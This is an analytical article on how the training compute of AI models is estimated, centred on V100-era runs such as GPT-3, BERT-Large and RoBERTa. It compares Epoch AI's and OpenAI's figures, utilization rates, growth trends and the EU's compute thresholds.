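| Evidence | Total computing ÷ final run |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 and its seven smaller versions | 1.14 |
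| EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter model | 1.5 |
| OPT-175B | about 2 |
| BLOOM | 2.7 |
| Olmo 3, pretraining only | 3.2 |
| Olmo 3, all stages | 5.6 |
| Research spending at three AI companies | 4 to 10 |

For GPT-3, a multiplier between 2 and 3 seems the most reasonable guess. The multipliers for OPT, BLOOM and Olmo 3's pretraining are all near that range, and OpenAI was working at an untried scale, so it probably needed more tests than EleutherAI did. At Lambda's price of $1.50 an hour, computing for the whole project would have cost about $11 million to $16 million, compared with $5.3 million for the final run. The project would have used roughly 2,600 to 3,900 megawatt-hours of electricity if the experiments drew as much power per GPU as the final run did. This was nearly true for Olmo 3, whose development took 82.2% of the GPU-hours and 80.9% of the GPU energy.

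## V100-era runs in the record of training compute, 2018 to 2026

Researchers keep lists of how many operations went into training each important AI model, which they use to measure how fast training compute has grown. Regulators also set legal thresholds in operations. Most entries in the lists are estimates, and the V100 runs are useful for testing them because several have enough published detail for anyone to redo the arithmetic.

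### OpenAI's 2018 list

The best-known early list is OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, usually called "AI and Compute". OpenAI counted operations when a paper described its model in enough detail. Otherwise it used the hardware-time method, normally assuming 33% utilization for GPUs and 17% for CPUs, based on its own experience. It aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, and in most cases it confirmed the details with the original researchers.

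OpenAI worked out both figures for a few models. Dividing the counted operations by the number the chips could have done at peak speed gives each run's implied utilization. It was about 31% for AlexNet (the 2012 image-recognition network), 24% for Google's automated search for network designs, and roughly 60% for the speech recogniser Deep Speech 2. An assumed utilization of 33% is within a factor of two of all three.

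The GPUs in these examples had no tensor cores, so each had only one sensible peak speed to multiply by. A V100 has a peak of 15.7 TFLOPS without its tensor cores and 125 with them, and older papers often omit whether the team used them.

### Epoch AI's database

Most people now use the list kept by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The list began as the data for a 2022 paper on compute trends and now covers more than 3,700 models.

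Epoch AI uses the same two methods as OpenAI. *Estimation*, part of its database documentation, says Epoch AI prefers counting because a hardware estimate usually requires a guess about utilization. *Estimation* puts typical utilization for large training runs at 30% to 50%. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues had earlier recommended 30% for large language models and 40% for other models, though they said they were uncertain which rate was best.

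One worked example in the documentation is a V100 run. OpenAI reported that the largest version of ImageGPT, a model that generates images, took roughly 2,500 V100-days. Assuming half precision and 30% utilization, Epoch AI calculates

2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10^12 × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

At the 19.7% that OpenAI later reported for GPT-3, the total would be 5.3 × 10^21, about a third less.

Epoch AI labels each record by how far off it might be, with 90% confidence:

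| Label | Likely error, in either direction | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | factor of 3 | reported directly, or only utilization assumed |
| Likely | factor of 10 | an ambiguous detail, such as the number format |
| Speculative | factor of about 30 | credible ranges for unreported hardware and training time |

The example for the middle category is MedBERT, which was trained for a week on one V100. The researchers didn't report the precision or whether they used the tensor cores, and Epoch AI estimates that the missing information alone could change the total by a factor of four.

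Epoch AI has a training compute figure for 1,429 of 3,731 models and a chip count for 860, but a model FLOPs utilization for only 63. So anyone estimating training compute from the hardware usually has to assume a utilization.

Estimates of a model's training compute can differ widely even when its entry is labeled "Confident". *Compute-intensive models*, a table of Epoch AI's records with notes on the calculations, gives two estimates for CodeFuse-13B, which was trained on 512 of Nvidia's A100s. The estimate based on hardware is 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, while the one based on counting operations is 7.8 × 10^22, a quarter as much. According to the note, the developers may have gone through their data several times, which would explain the gap.

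### BERT-Large: more than sixteen V100s could do

Brown and colleagues included a similar list in the GPT-3 paper, to compare their model with earlier ones. They put BERT-Large at 5.33 × 10^20 FLOP. Nvidia trained BERT-Large in 2.8 days on sixteen V100s, and doing that much work in that time would take

5.33 × 10^20 / (16 × 2.8 × 86,400) ≈ 138 × 10^12 operations per second

on each GPU. The V100's peak is 125 TFLOPS, so the figure can't describe Nvidia's run.

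Brown and colleagues used too high a token count in their compute estimate. They multiplied 6 by 355 million parameters and 250 billion tokens, but Google's million training steps covered at most 131 billion tokens, and only about 43 billion if the batches of shorter sequences also held 256 sequences each.

The 250 billion figure may come from a batch of 512 sequences instead of 256, though this is a guess. A million steps with 512 full-length sequences each would total 262 billion tokens, which is close, and Yang You and colleagues used a batch of 512 as their baseline when they developed LAMB. The parameter count of 355 million is also slightly off, because it is the size of RoBERTa, but that adds only 4%.

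Nvidia's own token count depends on its recipe. Here is what each plausible recipe would have required of the sixteen GPUs:

| Recipe | Tokens | FLOP | TFLOPS per GPU | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper's figure | 250 billion | 5.3 × 10^20 | 138 | 110% |
| BERT paper, all sequences at full length | 131 billion | 2.7 × 10^20 | 69 | 55% |
| LAMB, 512 million sequences, 90% short | 85 billion | 1.7 × 10^20 | 45 | 36% |
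| BERT paper, 256 million sequences, 90% short | 43 billion | 8.7 × 10^19 | 22 | 18% |

Training entirely on full-length sequences would have required 69 TFLOPS, but Microsoft's faster DeepSpeed code later reached only 53 on sequences of that length. The two recipes with mostly short sequences imply plausible speeds, so Nvidia's run probably took between 0.9 and 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, a sixth to a third of the figure in the GPT-3 paper.

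The figure is also at least double the compute used in Google's original run, so it understates the jump to GPT-3. By the paper's numbers, GPT-3 took about 590 times as much compute as BERT-Large. Using the recounted totals for Google's run, GPT-3 took between 1,200 and 3,600 times as much.

### RoBERTa-Large: two totals, a factor of two apart

For RoBERTa-Large, Brown and colleagues give 4.26 × 10^21 FLOP, while Epoch AI gives 8.5 × 10^21. A recount supports the lower figure. The final model trained for 500,000 steps on batches of about 8,000 sequences, each with 512 tokens. That makes 2.05 trillion tokens, and

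6 × 355 × 10^6 × 2.05 × 10^12 ≈ 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

Epoch AI's higher figure is probably an average of the two methods. Several entries in *Compute-intensive models* combine a count with a hardware estimate by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. RoBERTa's first 100,000 steps took about a day on 1,024 V100s, so all 500,000 would have taken about five days. At 30% utilization, that is

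1,024 × 5 × 86,400 × 125 × 10^12 × 0.3 ≈ 1.66 × 10^22 FLOP.

The geometric mean of this and the count is 8.5 × 10^21, which matches Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI probably calculated its figure this way, though the match could be a coincidence.

The hardware estimate is almost four times the count because it assumes 30% of peak, and RoBERTa's GPUs ran at about 8%. The first 100,000 steps needed about 8.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which over 1,024 GPU-days is about 10 TFLOPS per GPU. The reported training time of "approximately one day" is imprecise, but the GPUs would have had to finish in a little over six hours to reach 30%. The count is therefore a much better estimate, and averaging it with the hardware estimate doubled the figure.

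A careless estimate that missed the later steps and assumed one day at 30% would have come closer, at 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, a quarter below the count. It would have been close only because two mistakes almost cancel out, since the run was five times as long as assumed and the GPUs were nearly four times as slow.

### GPT-3: a firm total and a doubtful cluster size

GPT-3's training compute doesn't have this problem. The figure in the *Compute-intensive models* note, 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, comes from the operation count in the GPT-3 paper. That count doesn't use the number of GPUs, so an error in the number of GPUs can't affect the trend in training compute.

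Epoch AI lists GPT-3's cluster size as 10,000 chips, but OpenAI never gave that figure. The real number was probably between 1,600 and 10,000.

To see how much this matters, take the thirteen models since 2018 in Epoch AI's series of the largest training runs with known cluster sizes. They run from RoBERTa in 2019 to xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, with 200,000 chips. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the chip counts gives these growth rates:

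| GPUs assumed for GPT-3 | Growth in cluster size |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.97 times a year |
| 5,000 | 2.03 times a year |
| 1,600 | 2.14 times a year |

The number of GPUs assumed for GPT-3 barely affects the long-run growth rate, but it changes the pattern in between. If GPT-3 used 10,000 GPUs, its cluster was the largest in the series until GPT-4 in 2023, and the other runs of 2021 and 2022 were smaller, with 2,048 to 6,144 chips. If it used a few thousand, cluster sizes rose fairly steadily.

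Epoch AI fitted trends to a larger set of frontier models since 2018 and found that the number of chips grew by 1.69 times a year, training time by 1.53 times and the speed of each chip by 1.41 times. A single model would affect those rates less than it affects a fit to thirteen models. If GPT-3's cluster were smaller, its run would also be longer, because the GPU-days stay the same. Correcting GPT-3's cluster size and training time would therefore attribute more of the growth to cluster size and less to training time, without changing the product of the two growth rates.

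RoBERTa's doubled total affects the compute trend more than GPT-3's chip count does. Across the same thirteen models, training compute grows by a factor of 4.9 a year with Epoch AI's figure for RoBERTa and 5.1 with the recounted one. RoBERTa is the earliest point in the series, where an error changes the slope most.

### Utilization from the V100 to the H100

Most of the large V100 runs fell below the 30% to 50% that Epoch AI now considers typical. Later runs on Nvidia's A100, with a peak of 312 TFLOPS, and H100, with a peak of 989, mostly fall within it:

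| Run | Chip | Utilization | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, first 100,000 steps | V100 | 8% | count ÷ GPU time |
| Megatron-LM, 8.3 billion parameters | V100 | 15% | count ÷ GPU time |
| GPT-3 | V100 | 15% to 20%* | reported speed |
| Turing-NLG | V100 | 25% to 33%* | reported speed |
| OPT-175B | A100 | 35% to 47%* | reported speed |
| GLM-130B | A100 | 32.5% | reported |
| Luminous-supreme | A100 | 48% | count ÷ GPU time |
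| Llama 2 70B | A100 | 43% | count ÷ GPU time |
| MegaScale test, 175 billion parameters | A100 | 54% | count ÷ GPU time |
| Nemotron-4 340B | H100 | 41% to 42% | reported |

*The lower figure applies if the reported speed includes operations that the GPUs repeated to save memory.

The GLM-130B team at Tsinghua University reported 43.3% utilization counting the repeated operations and 32.5% without them. The ratio is almost exactly 4 to 3, as expected when GPUs do 8 operations per parameter instead of 6. The distinction also matters for OPT-175B, Meta's replica of GPT-3. Lockwood gives a speed of 147 TFLOPS per GPU and a total of 4.30 × 10^23 FLOP, but the model needed only 3.15 × 10^23 if Meta trained on 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI did. Recomputation would account for roughly this difference.

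MegaScale, training software from ByteDance, offers the cleanest comparison with GPT-3, because its test model had the same number of parameters and the same 300 billion tokens. According to the records in *Compute-intensive models*, the job takes 1.75 days on 12,288 A100s, or 21,500 GPU-days. GPT-3 took about 147,700. The A100's higher peak speed accounts for a factor of 2.5, and better utilization for the remaining 2.75. (The record also contains a slip. It puts the operation count at 2.29 × 10^23, when 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion is 3.15 × 10^23, so the average that Epoch AI entered is about 15% too low.)

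A default of 30% can therefore be too high or too low. It overstates RoBERTa's utilization almost fourfold and understates that of Luminous-supreme, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha, by more than a third. Aleph Alpha reported about 839,000 GPU-hours, and counting operations implies that its A100s ran at 48% of peak.

Nemotron-4, which Nvidia trained on up to 6,144 H100s, has the only H100 figure in the table. At 41% to 42% of peak, each GPU did about 410 TFLOPS of useful work, 17 times GPT-3's reported speed per GPU. Its utilization is lower than MegaScale's, so newer chips haven't always meant higher utilization. Among 22 frontier models with estimates, Epoch AI found that utilization rose slightly, by a factor of 1.1 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 1.2. Epoch AI left utilization out of its breakdown of growth because the sample was so small.

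A cluster can use its GPUs efficiently during each step and still spend much of a run not training. Lockwood calculates that OPT-175B's GPUs were making progress for only 52% to 59% of the run, which lasted 56 to 63 days depending on how one counts. Multiplying the full calendar time by the reported speed would therefore overstate the training compute by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. OpenAI hasn't published the uptime of the GPT-3 run, so nobody can make the same correction there.

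### How fast training compute has grown

In 2018 OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold each year. GPT-3 fell far below that trend. OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Google's DeepMind published in October 2017, took 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, or about 1,700 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3, published 31 months later, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. On the trend, it would have taken nearly 600 times as much.

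The comparison is starker in Epoch AI's records, which list 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, slightly more than for GPT-3. The AlphaGo Zero total is far less certain than GPT-3's because it is an indirect estimate, and the two published figures for it differ by a factor of more than two.

More recent estimates of the growth rate are lower and agree fairly well with one another:

| Source | Models | Growth per year |
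|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | largest runs, 2012 to 2018 | about 10 times |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | most notable models since 2010 | 4.1 times |
| Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* | notable models since 2010 | 4.4 times |
| Epoch AI | frontier models since 2018 | 4.2 times |
| Epoch AI | frontier language models since 2020 | about 5 times |

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes this growth mainly to larger clusters, which by then had passed 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, as of September 2025, puts the growth at 4.4 times a year, or a doubling roughly every six months. For language models, the rate is about 5 times a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run.

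GPT-3 is a good starting point for a rough check of the growth rate because its compute total is firm. Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much compute and appeared 5.1 years later, so growth between the two averaged 4.2 times a year. An error in a single total matters less over a longer period. Even if GPT-3's figure were a third too low, the rate would fall only to 3.9 times a year.

Training compute figures are less certain for the newest models than for older ones. Epoch AI's list of very large models gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, while its table of cluster sizes gives 2.1 × 10^26, over three times as much. OpenAI published GPT-3's parameter and token counts, so anyone can calculate its training compute. For many later models, Epoch AI has to infer compute from test scores. When it tested this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on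 average.

### The claim that GPT-2 became 600 times cheaper to train

Willison quotes Andrej Karpathy as saying in January 2026 that a model trained with nanochat, his open-source training program, had beaten GPT-2 on CORE, a combined score over 22 tests. The run took 3.04 hours on one server with eight H100s and cost about $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original GPT-2 run. The cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Many of the improvements came from another open-source project, modded-nanogpt.

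The arithmetic is correct, but the $43,000 is a list price. If we start instead from Strubell and colleagues' low estimate of $12,902, the cost fell by a factor of 177, or a factor of 2.1 per year.

The quote also repeats the label "32 TPU v3 chips" for what were almost certainly 32 four-chip devices. The mistake doesn't affect the 600, but it does affect any attempt to explain where the saving came from. At peak speed, eight H100s could do at most

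8 × 3.04 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 8.7 × 10^19 FLOP

in 3.04 hours. The 32 devices could do 9.5 × 10^21 in their week, 110 times as much, while 32 chips could do only 27 times as much. If utilization was similar in both runs, better methods and data reduced the necessary arithmetic by a factor of about 110, and cheaper arithmetic supplied the other factor of 5.4. Someone who took "chips" literally would credit better methods with a factor of 27 and cheaper hardware with a factor of more than 20.

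Karpathy's $73 excludes the cost of the experiments that produced the faster recipe, just as the $43,000 excludes the cost of OpenAI's experiments. The comparison also covers only one level of performance on one set of tests, so it doesn't show that training the best models became cheaper, and developers spent the savings on larger runs.

### GPT-3 and the EU's thresholds

Regulators adopted training compute as a rough measure of a model's capabilities because developers can estimate it before they test the model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat training compute above 10^23 FLOP as an indication that a model that can generate text, images or video is general-purpose AI. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed additional requirements on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

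GPT-3's training compute was 3.1 times the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP and about 1/32 of the upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so no plausible correction to the count would move it across either. Epoch AI found only two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2020. The other V100 models in this comparison used well under that amount, with Turing-NLG at about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. At GPT-3's training speed, 10,000 V100s would have taken about 470 days to reach 10^25 FLOP.

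By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it estimated were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 was the first, and its total comes from the hardware-time method, using secondhand reports of the chips and training time. The central estimate is 2.1 × 10^25, but the 90% interval in *Compute-intensive models* runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, so GPT-4 may have been slightly below 10^25. Epoch AI thought another 22 models were probably below 10^25 but couldn't rule out higher totals.
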